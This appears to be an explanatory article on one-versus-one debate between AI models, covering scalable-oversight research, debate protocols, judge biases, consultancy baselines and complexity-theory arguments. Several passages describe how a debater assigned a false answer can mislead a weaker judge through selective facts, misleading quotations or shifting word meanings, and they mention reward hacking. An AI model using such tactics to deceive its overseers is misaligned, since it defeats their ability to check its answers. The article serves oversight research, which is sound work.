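# One-versus-one debate between AI models for paradoxical and highly uncertain questions

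## What is a one-versus-one debate between AI models?

In a one-versus-one debate, two AI models, called debaters, argue for opposing answers to the same question, and a separate judge reads the exchange and decides between them. The judge can be a person or a third model, and is usually less knowledgeable or less capable than the debaters. Researchers have worked on the idea since 2018, at first as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Since 2023, many others have used the word "debate" more loosely, for almost any conversation in which several models try to improve an answer.

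The debaters are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue any text that a user or another program gives them. That text is called the prompt. A debater can be just a language model with a prompt that gives it a side to defend, so a single model can play both parts, with one copy told to argue for yes and another told to argue for no. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that all participants used the same underlying model in 81.5% of the approaches. Researchers call each participant an agent, meaning a model together with its prompt and any memory or tools its designers give it.

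Language models also choose their words partly by chance. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely word. The same prompt can therefore give different answers on different runs. In a method called sampling, researchers run one prompt several times and compare the answers. Some designers propose deciding when to hold a debate based on whether the sampled answers agree.

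### Who sends messages to whom

The topology of a multi-agent system is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Motger and colleagues describe it with two sets, V for the agents and E for the one-way links between them, which together make up a directed graph, written G = (V, E). A link (u, v) means that agent u can send a message to agent v. In a debate where agents A and B read what the other has written, E contains only (A, B) and (B, A).

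If each of n agents can write to all the others, each has n − 1 recipients, so the group has n(n − 1) one-way links. Two debaters have 2 links, three agents have 6 and five have 20. There are no links when a single model answers alone or when several models answer separately.

| Arrangement | Agents that answer | Directed links among them | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 0 | The model's own reply |
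| Voting among five | 5 | 0 | A count of the answers |
| One-versus-one debate | 2 | 2 | The judge's verdict |
| Fully connected committee of five | 5 | 20 | Vote, consensus or synthesis |

These counts leave out the judge, who adds one incoming link from each debater, and more if the judge can question them. The number of links also roughly indicates how expensive a system is to run. In each round of a fully connected committee of five, every member reads four other answers, so the system delivers 20 messages, compared with 2 in a debate.

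Voting means taking the most common answer among agents or samples that have not communicated. When the samples all come from one model, researchers also call it self-consistency. *Debate or Vote* (2025) starts with agents that answer independently, then lets each agent read its neighbours' answers. This order is sensible because the two arrangements can use the same agents and differ only in who can read whose answers. If five agents that communicate do better than five that don't, communication is probably the reason. A comparison between a debate and a committee is harder to interpret because both the number of agents and the way the system reaches its decision change. Debaters also have sides to defend, while committee members are usually free to change their minds.

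A committee is a group of three or more agents who answer the same question, may read and revise one another's answers, and finish by vote, consensus or synthesis. The agents don't all have to be connected to one another. In a ring, each agent receives answers only from the one before it, and in a star, a central agent collects the others' answers. Motger and colleagues found that 72.2% of approaches connect every agent to every other, while 23.2% use a structured network such as a chain, ring, star or tree. In 88.7% of approaches, the connections stay the same throughout. The survey attributes this uniformity to convention, since few studies have compared topologies.

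The graph doesn't distinguish debate from cooperation, because two agents working toward a common answer have the same two links as two opponents. The survey therefore treats the two-agent case as the smallest instance of full connection, and its 72.2% includes both. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) sorts multi-agent systems into chains, stars and meshes, and places adversarial debate under meshes, beside simulated financial markets. An exchange is a one-versus-one debate because of its roles: the debaters hold opposing positions, and someone else decides. The survey uses the term "stance" for a predefined position that the prompt obliges an agent to defend. Assigned stances guarantee that each side has an advocate, but Motger and colleagues point out that they can also produce conflict over a question that did not call for any.

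Debate systems differ in who decides the outcome. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of the surveyed approaches, and a designated judge decides in 39.1%. Designers tend to choose between the two according to the type of question, though largely out of habit. Systems for mathematics and logic, where an answer is right or wrong, mostly use voting, while systems for judging the quality of a text or weighing a medical diagnosis more often use a judge.

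### Two lines of research under one word

The older line of research concerns oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents against each other in a game that a human judge decides. They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for them to judge directly, a problem now called scalable oversight. Debate here is primarily a training method, and after training, the system can answer without debating. The experiment requires a gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, and the possibility that one debater is trying to mislead.

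The newer line of research uses debate to improve accuracy. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether several copies of a model can reach a better answer together than one copy reaches alone. The copies read one another's answers and revise their own until they converge, without a judge. Nothing in this setup rewards deception. The method requires no further training, and the natural baselines are a single model's answer and a vote among several answers.

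Results from one line of research do not easily transfer to the other. If a debate between two copies of a model raises accuracy when a third copy is the judge, that is useful to anyone who wants better answers, but it does not show whether a weaker judge could have followed the argument. An experiment in which debate helps a poorly informed judge choose between two answers may be of little interest to an engineer whose model could have answered the question unaided. The two lines also overlap. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) used two opponents and a judge, much as in the oversight work, but to make a model's answers more accurate.

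Motger and colleagues compared the definitions in three early papers and concluded that the field has no widely accepted definition of debate. The definitions differed on whether a debate must end in consensus and whether it needs a judge. The criteria in their own survey are broad. Two or more AI agents must discuss the same task and be able to put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a model that reviews its own work and a critic whose comments receive no reply. Because the survey also excludes debates with human participants, and its search began from papers that use the phrase "multi-agent debate", its percentages probably describe research on accuracy much better than research on oversight.

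Papers also use the word "committee" inconsistently. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes voting, debating and committee topologies. In its "debating" topology, models read one another's responses and revise their own until more than half agree, which is a committee by the definition given above. In its "committee" topology, a coordinator queries the other models one after another. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a committee can have two or three members, and a "chairman" model can merge their views into a final answer. Readers comparing findings across papers therefore have to check the number of agents, their stances and who decides the answer, rather than rely on the names.

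### A proposal for dividing the work

If no arrangement of models is best for every question, a system could choose one for each question. Some designers of multi-agent systems propose using a one-versus-one debate when a question is paradoxical or when a model's answers to it have high entropy, meaning they vary widely. They propose using a committee for other questions.

This rule is a design proposal, not a finding. It is appealing because a committee whose members all start from the obvious answer to a paradox may simply confirm it, even if it is wrong, whereas a debate requires one side to argue for something else. When answers vary widely, the debaters also have a real disagreement to work on. But evidence that debate helps with hard questions would not be enough to justify the rule. Debate would have to do better than a committee on the questions assigned to it, and the committee would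 have to do better than debate, or as well for less money, on the rest.

No single paper seems to have proposed the whole rule. The closest early precedent for the half about paradoxes is *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, which used two-sided debate on questions where first instincts are mostly wrong. The half about entropy is closer to an explicit published rule. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested a controller that samples three answers and starts a two-agent debate only if all three differ. Otherwise it keeps the majority answer. The fallback is therefore a vote rather than a committee, and the two debating agents may revise their positions, so they are not strict opponents. *EVINCE* (Chang, 2024) had earlier used entropy to regulate how contentious a dialogue between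 models should be, encouraging contention when statistical measures showed that the models' views were far apart.

Other systems also choose an arrangement to fit the question, but by different criteria. *DOVA* (2026), a system for automated research, reserves debate for "evaluative queries", which ask for an assessment. An agent called Bull argues in favour and one called Bear argues against. Each sees the other's arguments so far, and a final step summarises the case and lists the strengths that Bear failed to rebut. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) has a menu of components, including a single reasoning model, a majority vote and a debate, each with a written description of its uses. The stated purpose of debate is to provide diverse perspectives, with no mention of paradox.

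The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that arranges several commercial models afresh for each question. It recommends multi-round debate and tree-shaped topologies for fields that depend on specialised factual knowledge, which is neither of the conditions in the proposed rule. In one of its examples, Gemini and Opus gave solutions to a mathematical problem that differed in a single integer, and a GPT model found the error by deriving the numbers again. This resembles a one-versus-one debate but is not one, because the GPT model decided between the two answers by its own calculation, not by judging an argument between opponents.

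### Paradoxical is not the same as high-entropy

A paradox is an apparently sound argument for a conclusion that seems absurd or contradictory. The conclusion may be true, as with the claim that in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. It may be false, as in Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start. Some paradoxes, such as the sentence "This sentence is false", have no agreed solution. Whether something is a paradox depends on how an argument relates to what people find believable, and repeatedly sampling from a model cannot establish that.

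Entropy, in contrast, measures how widely a set of answers varies, in bits. Three identical answers have an entropy of zero, a split of two against one gives about 0.9, and three different answers give about 1.6. Hu and colleagues used a threshold of 1, which with three samples selects exactly the cases where no two answers agree. Designers can also measure entropy during a discussion. The agents in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) stop once the entropy of their positions falls below a set level, and the answer with the most support wins.

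High entropy is common on questions that are not paradoxical. Hu and colleagues sampled three answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to each of 300 questions that required connecting two to four facts. The three answers agreed on 127 questions, split two to one on 99 and were all different on 74. Ministral 3 8B, a model of similar size from Mistral, gave three different answers on 93 of the same questions. Entropy depends on the model and its temperature as well as the question, so a designer who replaces the model will send a different set of questions to debate.

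A paradoxical question can also have low entropy. A well-known paradox appears many times in a model's training text, usually with the standard solution, and the model will probably repeat that solution on every run. Less familiar puzzles can produce agreement on the wrong answer. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* describes a case in which a model gave the same incorrect number whether it reasoned step by step or reviewed its own work. A controller that checks only for scattered answers would not start a debate on such a question. The proposed rule therefore needs a second test to recognise paradoxes, for which the designer has no ready formula comparable to entropy.

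## How is a debate run, step by step?

When a system sends a question to debate, a program prompts the models and passes their speeches between them. In a common design, each debater speaks three times before the judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this design, and several later experiments borrowed from it.

### From the question to the verdict

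The designer first needs a question and two rival answers. Researchers usually take these from a multiple-choice test, so they know which answer is correct. Khan and colleagues paired the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. Outside an experiment, nobody supplies the two answers. A yes-or-no question already has two sides. But if a model has given three answers, the system must drop one before the debate begins. If neither remaining answer is right, the judge cannot pick the right one.

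The program then assigns the positions, generally at random. It sends each debater the rules, the answer to defend and the transcript so far. In the first round, each debater makes an opening statement without seeing the other's. In the second, each reads the openings and attacks the opponent's case. In the third, each reads the attacks and makes a closing statement defending its own answer. Khan and colleagues considered three rounds the minimum for this kind of exchange.

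The six speeches can also be structured differently. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), debaters argued about detective stories. Each side first set out only facts, then accused a suspect, and finally rebutted the other side's accusation. Rebuttals could not include new evidence, so neither side could hold back a fact until it was too late for the other to respond.

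Debaters can also reason in private. Khan and colleagues gave each model a scratchpad, a marked part of its output that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. A debater can use it to look for weaknesses in its own case without revealing them to its opponent.

In many experiments, the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Judges saw only the passages that debaters chose to quote, at most 1.8% of an average story per round. Hiding the story gives the debaters knowledge the judge lacks, even if the judge is just as intelligent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested questions on which everyone saw the same material and the judge was often a weaker model. That is closer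 to the proposed rule, because a paradox rarely depends on a document that only one party has read.

After the last round, the judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict. In the original design by Irving and colleagues, the debaters instead continued until one saw no way to change the judge's mind and resigned. A debater also lost by switching to a new answer partway through.

### An example: is 3,599 prime?

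Suppose the question is whether 3,599 is a prime number, meaning that no whole numbers except 1 and itself divide it exactly. One debater has to argue yes and the other no. The yes side can open with true but misleading facts: the number is odd, it does not end in 5, and dividing it by 3, 7, 11 or 13 leaves a remainder. The no side opens by stating that 59 × 61 = 3,599. In the next two rounds, the yes side can list more numbers that do not divide 3,599 exactly, or deny that the multiplication is right, and the no side can show its working. The judge calculates that 59 × 60 is 3,540, adds another 59 to get 3,599, and decides in favor of the no side.

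The judge might never have found those factors alone. Someone who tried each prime in order from 2 would fail sixteen times before reaching 59, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. For a twenty-digit number, the same search could take about 455 million divisions, while the check is still one multiplication. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) states the general principle: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one."

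The debate would be harder to settle if the number were 3,607, which is prime. The yes side would have no factors to show, and no equally short proof. The no side could only offer false factors, such as 7 and 515, and the judge would find that their product is 3,605. After a few such failures, the judge could reasonably conclude that 3,607 is prime, but only if the no side could have found factors had there been any.

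Each speech, including the debater's private reasoning, takes one model call. Two debaters speaking three times each make six calls, and the verdict makes seven. If the debaters speak simultaneously, the program can run both calls in a round at once, so the debate takes only as long as four consecutive calls. Some refinements add calls. Kenton and colleagues had their debaters draft each speech four times and then pick the most persuasive draft, for 31 calls per debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used only one solution and one critique in its shortest format but sampled the judge's verdict eight times, for ten calls in total.

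As a debate gets longer, the amount of reading grows faster than the number of calls, because the models reread the transcript in every round. If each speech is 150 words long, the debaters and the judge together read 2,700 words of transcript in a three-round debate. Doubling the debate to six rounds raises the number of calls from 7 to 13, but it quadruples the reading to 10,800 words. The extra rounds may not be worth the added computation. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between one round and three.

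### Who speaks first

Turns are simultaneous if neither debater sees the other's speech until both have finished, and sequential if the second speaker can reply to the first within the same round. Sequential turns produce more direct replies, but they give the second speaker the last word. The "adversarial debate" in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is sequential. A negative agent reads the affirmative agent's solution before writing its own, and answers the affirmative's latest message in every round.

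*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential turns and found no significant difference in how often the judge was right. Both findings can be true, because if the correct side speaks second in half of the debates, a preference for the second speaker helps that side about as often as it hurts it, and average accuracy hardly changes.

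Michael and colleagues had their debaters, who were people in the main experiment, write openings simultaneously and then take turns. The judge saw each pair of speeches only after both had arrived, because the debater defending the false answer often took longer to write, and the delay could have revealed which answer was false. Some multi-agent systems randomise who speaks next, which Motger and colleagues describe as a way to reduce ordering bias and keep one agent from dominating.

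Even when both speeches are written simultaneously, one has to appear first on the page, and model judges often favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues therefore had their judges read every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident both times. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, and recommended randomising the order instead, which requires half as many judgements.

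That advice suits an experiment, where errors in opposite directions cancel out over hundreds of questions, but not a system answering a single question. A second reading in the opposite order takes one extra call and shows whether the verdict depends on the order, so it is probably worth doing when the answer matters.

### Length, evidence and questions

Word limits exist mainly because judges tend to prefer longer arguments. Khan and colleagues held a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per speech, and the longer speeches won more often. For their main experiments, they asked for about 100 words and rejected any speech shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Carro and colleagues set a limit of 100 words, partly to keep human judges attentive. However, a debater with a correct but complicated argument may not have room to explain it. Word limits matter even more when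 designers train debaters to win, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026.

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters can quote from a story the judge can't see. A program marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story word for word, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it, and the judge couldn't tell. Judges were less accurate when debaters could only argue, and most accurate when they could only quote. Khan and colleagues still allowed both arguments and quotations, because the resulting debates were easier to read and closer to how people use language models.

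An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence, so the check works best when an opponent can quote the missing part. It also requires something to quote. Irving and colleagues pointed out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. In the example of 3,599, the judge can repeat the multiplication, so it serves the same purpose as a quotation. When a question offers neither a text nor a calculation, the judge has only the arguments to go on.

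Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from changing the meaning of a word partway through an argument. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). The argument counts 5 twice, but if the opponent attacks either half, the debater can defend it by choosing a convenient meaning of "between". Cross-examination lets the opponent question a separate copy of the debater, restored to an earlier point in the debate, and quote its reply to the judge. The copy has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 without knowing which half the opponent will attack, and either answer exposes the mistake. This is easy to arrange with a language model, since the program can give it the earlier transcript, but neither Khan and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues used it.

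Judges can ask questions too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judge speaks after the two debaters in each of three rounds and can direct a question to either one. These questions are meant to steer the debate towards whatever the judge is unsure about. However, Khan and colleagues found that questions did not change human judges' accuracy and made model judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues left questions out of their 2024 debates for this reason.

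### What the judge reports

The simplest verdict is a choice between the two answers. A probability also shows whether the judge is nearly certain or guessing. Carro and colleagues asked for a choice and a separate confidence rating from 0 to 100, before and after the debate, to see what the debate had changed. In the 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from a model judge to get a similar measure of confidence. If six favoured one side, that side scored 0.75 and the other 0.25.

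Michael and colleagues asked human judges for a probability and scored them with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who stops at once and gives each answer 50% scores −1. Giving 90% to the correct answer scores about −0.15, and giving it only 10% scores about −3.3. The formula rewards judges for reporting what they actually believe. A judge who is 70% sure and says so can expect a score of about −0.88, while one who is 70% sure but claims to be 95% sure can expect about −1.35. The second term charges for the judge's time, so another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects to learn enough from it.

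Probabilities are particularly useful for the paradoxical and highly uncertain questions that the proposed rule covers. A judge who must pick a winner in a debate over an unsolved paradox will name one even if both arguments are weak. If the judge can answer 50% instead, the user at least learns that the debate did not settle the question.

### Who chooses the sides

Assigning each debater a side gives every answer an advocate, but models trained to be honest may defend a false answer badly. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, and that using the most tempting wrong answer made this less common. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently, because otherwise the two might end up defending the same position in different words.

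In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, one debater defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and the other must argue against it. This is closer to how a working system might use debate, since the system would start with a model's preferred answer and use the debate to test it.

In proposer-critic debate, no one defends a rival answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solves the problem and argues for its solution, and a critic decides whether to agree. Both can win, because the critic does not have to object to a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried instructing their critic either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered, or to make the strongest possible case against the solution. A judge who rejects the proposer's answer learns the right one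 only if there are two possible answers, as with whether 3,599 is prime. Rejecting one proposed value for a sum leaves every other value open.

Some systems have no judge. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models give verdicts on moral dilemmas with their reasons, read each other's responses if they disagree, and answer again. The debate ends when they agree, or after four rounds without a common answer. Agreement might mean that one model found a better argument or that one gave way, and no third party checks which.

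| Format | Who chooses the positions | Must the second agent disagree? | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned-side debate | The designer, usually at random | Yes | The judge chooses between two answers |
| Open debate | The first debater chooses, and the second takes the other side | Yes | The judge chooses between two answers |
| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer gives an answer, and the critic responds to it | Depends on its instructions | The judge accepts or rejects the proposer's answer |
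| Two agents with no judge | Each agent, and both can change their minds | No | Agreement, if the agents reach it before the last round |

### Consultancy as a baseline

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assigned the consultant the correct answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half. They also doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

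They chose the even split for two reasons. First, it means a judge facing a consultant starts with no clue about whether the consultant is right, just as the judge in an assigned-side debate starts with no clue about which debater is right. Second, it imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn only to sound right.

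However, forcing the consultant to defend false answers can make debate look better than it is. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and a capable model usually prefers the right one. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the correct answer on 84% of text questions that came with no hidden document. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would be right 84% of the time in open consultancy and 50% of the time in ordinary consultancy. If a debate on the same questions gave 75% accuracy, it would easily beat ordinary consultancy but still be less accurate than letting the model answer.

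Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate, specifically when the consultant has the wrong answer half of the time. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline so that it lacked only the critic.

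Another baseline, double consultancy, has two consultants argue for their answers independently, so the judge hears both cases but no rebuttals. Comparing it with debate helps separate the possible benefit of rebuttals from that of hearing more than one case. If debate does no better than double consultancy, the rebuttals are probably adding little. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in one study that trained models to debate.

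Open consultancy is not a perfect baseline either, because a judge can score well by deferring to a good model without checking anything. Kenton and colleagues therefore also reported the judge's accuracy separately for questions where the model chose the right answer and questions where it chose the wrong one. A judge who always defers scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

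## Why might two opponents bring out the truth?

In theory, each side in a debate gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe debate as a zero-sum game, in which one player can gain only what the other loses. A judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things. A false statement is risky because the opponent can win by pointing it out.

The argument depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues did not prove this, and they expected whether it holds to depend on the setting. If it does hold, honesty should win under optimal play, where each player makes the best available statement at every turn and expects the opponent to do the same. Irving and colleagues hoped to approach optimal play through self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. Self-play had already produced programs stronger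 than any human at Go and chess.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side has no useful reply. Most of the relevant facts, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska, never come up. But if Alice had known a better objection to Bali, she would have used it. So when strong debaters choose one line of argument, their choice is evidence about all the others they could have made.

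Lying is hard partly because a lie has to fit everything else the judge can check. Irving and colleagues built a game for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge doesn't, and each debater can reveal a single pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the honest debater says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. The liar has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie gives the opponent another place to look, until the two disagree about the colour of one pixel. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult against people who knew the game, but they left formal experiments for later.

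In this original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so optimal debaters should both tell the truth. When sides are assigned, one debater has to defend the false answer, and the theory predicts only that the other will win. It predicts even less about a model prompted but not trained to debate, since it may play far from optimally.

### From checking an answer to judging a debate

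Irving and colleagues made the argument more precise with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They then asked which problems the judge could settle with different kinds of help.

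| What the judge receives | Condition for "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question q alone | H(q) | P |
| The question and one supporting statement x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A statement x and a reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A longer exchange of statements and replies | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the second row, a single agent tries to convince the judge, and the correct answer is yes if some statement passes the judge's check. For example, the statement "59 × 61" is enough to show that 3,599 has factors. In the third row, Alice needs a statement that passes the judge's check whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition.

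If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. If each player has ten choices per turn and the game lasts 20 moves, there are 10²⁰ possible games, far too many for a judge to examine. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

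A judge can therefore supervise reasoning far too long for the judge to reproduce. However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called the results analogies and did not expect real training methods to reach all of PSPACE. They argued that a weak judge does not by itself limit what debate can achieve. The limit could instead come from the debaters or the training.

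### Finding one wrong number among 1,024

Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices that add up to £512,000, and Alice claims the total is £512,090. Bob disputes this. The judge has access to the invoices but no time to add them up.

Alice first has to give a subtotal for each half of the pile. She says that the first 512 invoices come to £256,040 and the rest to £256,050. The judge checks that these figures add up to her total. They do, but since the total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong too. Bob has added up the invoices himself and knows that the second half comes to only £255,960, so he names that half. Alice now has to split it into two groups of 256, and Bob again names a group with a false subtotal. They continue in this way until only one invoice is left. After these ten halvings, Alice has to claim that this invoice is for £590. The judge looks at it, sees that it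 is for £500, and decides for Bob.

The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice, whereas checking the whole pile would have taken 1,023 additions. Alice could have spread the £90 over several invoices, but Bob would only have needed to follow one of the errors. If her total had been right, Bob could not have won, because she would have given true subtotals at every stage and the last invoice would have matched her claim whichever halves he named.

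The work grows slowly because each extra halving doubles the number of invoices the debate can cover. Twenty halvings are enough for about a million invoices, and thirty for about a billion. Irving and colleagues used the same method for counting the primes below a very large number, where the judge ends up testing whether one number is prime. It also works for a long deterministic simulation. Alice states the result at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they keep halving until they disagree about one step.

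Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose result does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. They call this cross-examination, although nobody questions an earlier copy of a debater, as in the method described above. For a circuit with s gates, the judge has to read at most

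log₂(s) + 3

bits. If there are about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob has named, one bit for Alice's result and two for the inputs, or 23 in all. A billion gates would need only ten more.

No method can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can look at no more than 2ᵏ different places across all the values those bits could take. If the answer depends on every one of 1,024 input bits, the judge must read at least 10. The main theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* extends the result to every problem that an efficient debate can settle, showing that for a question n bits long, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n.

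These bounds cover only what the judge reads. In the example with a million gates, Alice still has to write a million results and Bob has to find the wrong one, and the theorem assumes that both have unlimited ability. The few bits the judge reads can also be hard to understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The debate has to continue until it reaches an inference simple enough for the judge to check, and even that inference may use concepts the judge doesn't know.

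### A test with handwritten digits

In 2018, language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pixels instead of sentences, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels that contained ink, and it never saw a whole image. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

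In the debate, both players saw the whole image. The honest player named the correct digit and the liar named another, and they took turns revealing one inked pixel each. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

The judge's improvement in the debate is unlikely to come from having fewer options. It chose among ten digits when it worked alone and only two in each debate, which by itself should make its task easier. But Irving and colleagues gave the liar an advantage by playing nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and requiring the honest player to win them all. If the judge had decided each game by tossing a coin, the honest player would have won all nine only about 0.2% of the time.

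The result depended heavily on the rule that the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar did not have to name one and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The remaining successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. A liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the players could not reveal blank pixels. Showing a blank spot where an 8 needs ink could have refuted the lie.

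The players in this experiment chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge. Their play was therefore close to optimal, unlike that of debating language models. The liar also couldn't show the judge a false pixel, so it could mislead only by choosing which true ones to reveal.

### Questions on which a short debate favours the wrong side

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the pixel game into a general model. The world is a list of features, and each debater makes one argument per round, which truthfully reveals one feature. The judge updates correctly on each fact but does not account for the debaters choosing facts that suit them. The winning answer's error ranges from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (as wrong as possible).

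If the answer depends on no more than N features, the honest debater can reveal all of them without help, so the true answer wins. With one more relevant feature, this is no longer guaranteed. Kovařík and Carey constructed questions of that kind on which the error can reach 1, and others on which it averages one half.

The sum of 1,024 invoices depends on 1,024 features, so an honest debater in this model would need 1,024 rounds to be sure of winning. The debate between Alice and Bob needs only ten halvings because Alice has to commit to subtotals that Bob can later show to be false. Kovařík and Carey left such commitments out of their model to keep it simple, but considered them critical to the success of debate. This suggests that the rules of a debate should force debaters to make broad claims that an opponent can break into parts, rather than let them list favourable facts.

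Some questions are unfair because one side needs more rounds than the other to make its case. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its main parts are sound, and before the debate each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The bridge is in fact safe. In a three-round debate, the honest side can show that three parts are sound, while the other side talks about something irrelevant. The judge then gives the remaining seven parts a (1/2)⁷ chance of all being sound, which is less than 1%, and concludes that the bridge is unsafe. The honest side loses even though it had no better strategy.

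Other debates are unstable, because every new fact can reverse the answer. If the question is whether an odd number of lights are on in a building, a judge who has seen all but one of the lights is still only 50% sure of the answer. A judge who expects most of the unseen lights to be off will do worse, because they will be confident after every statement and will change sides each time a debater reveals another light that is on.

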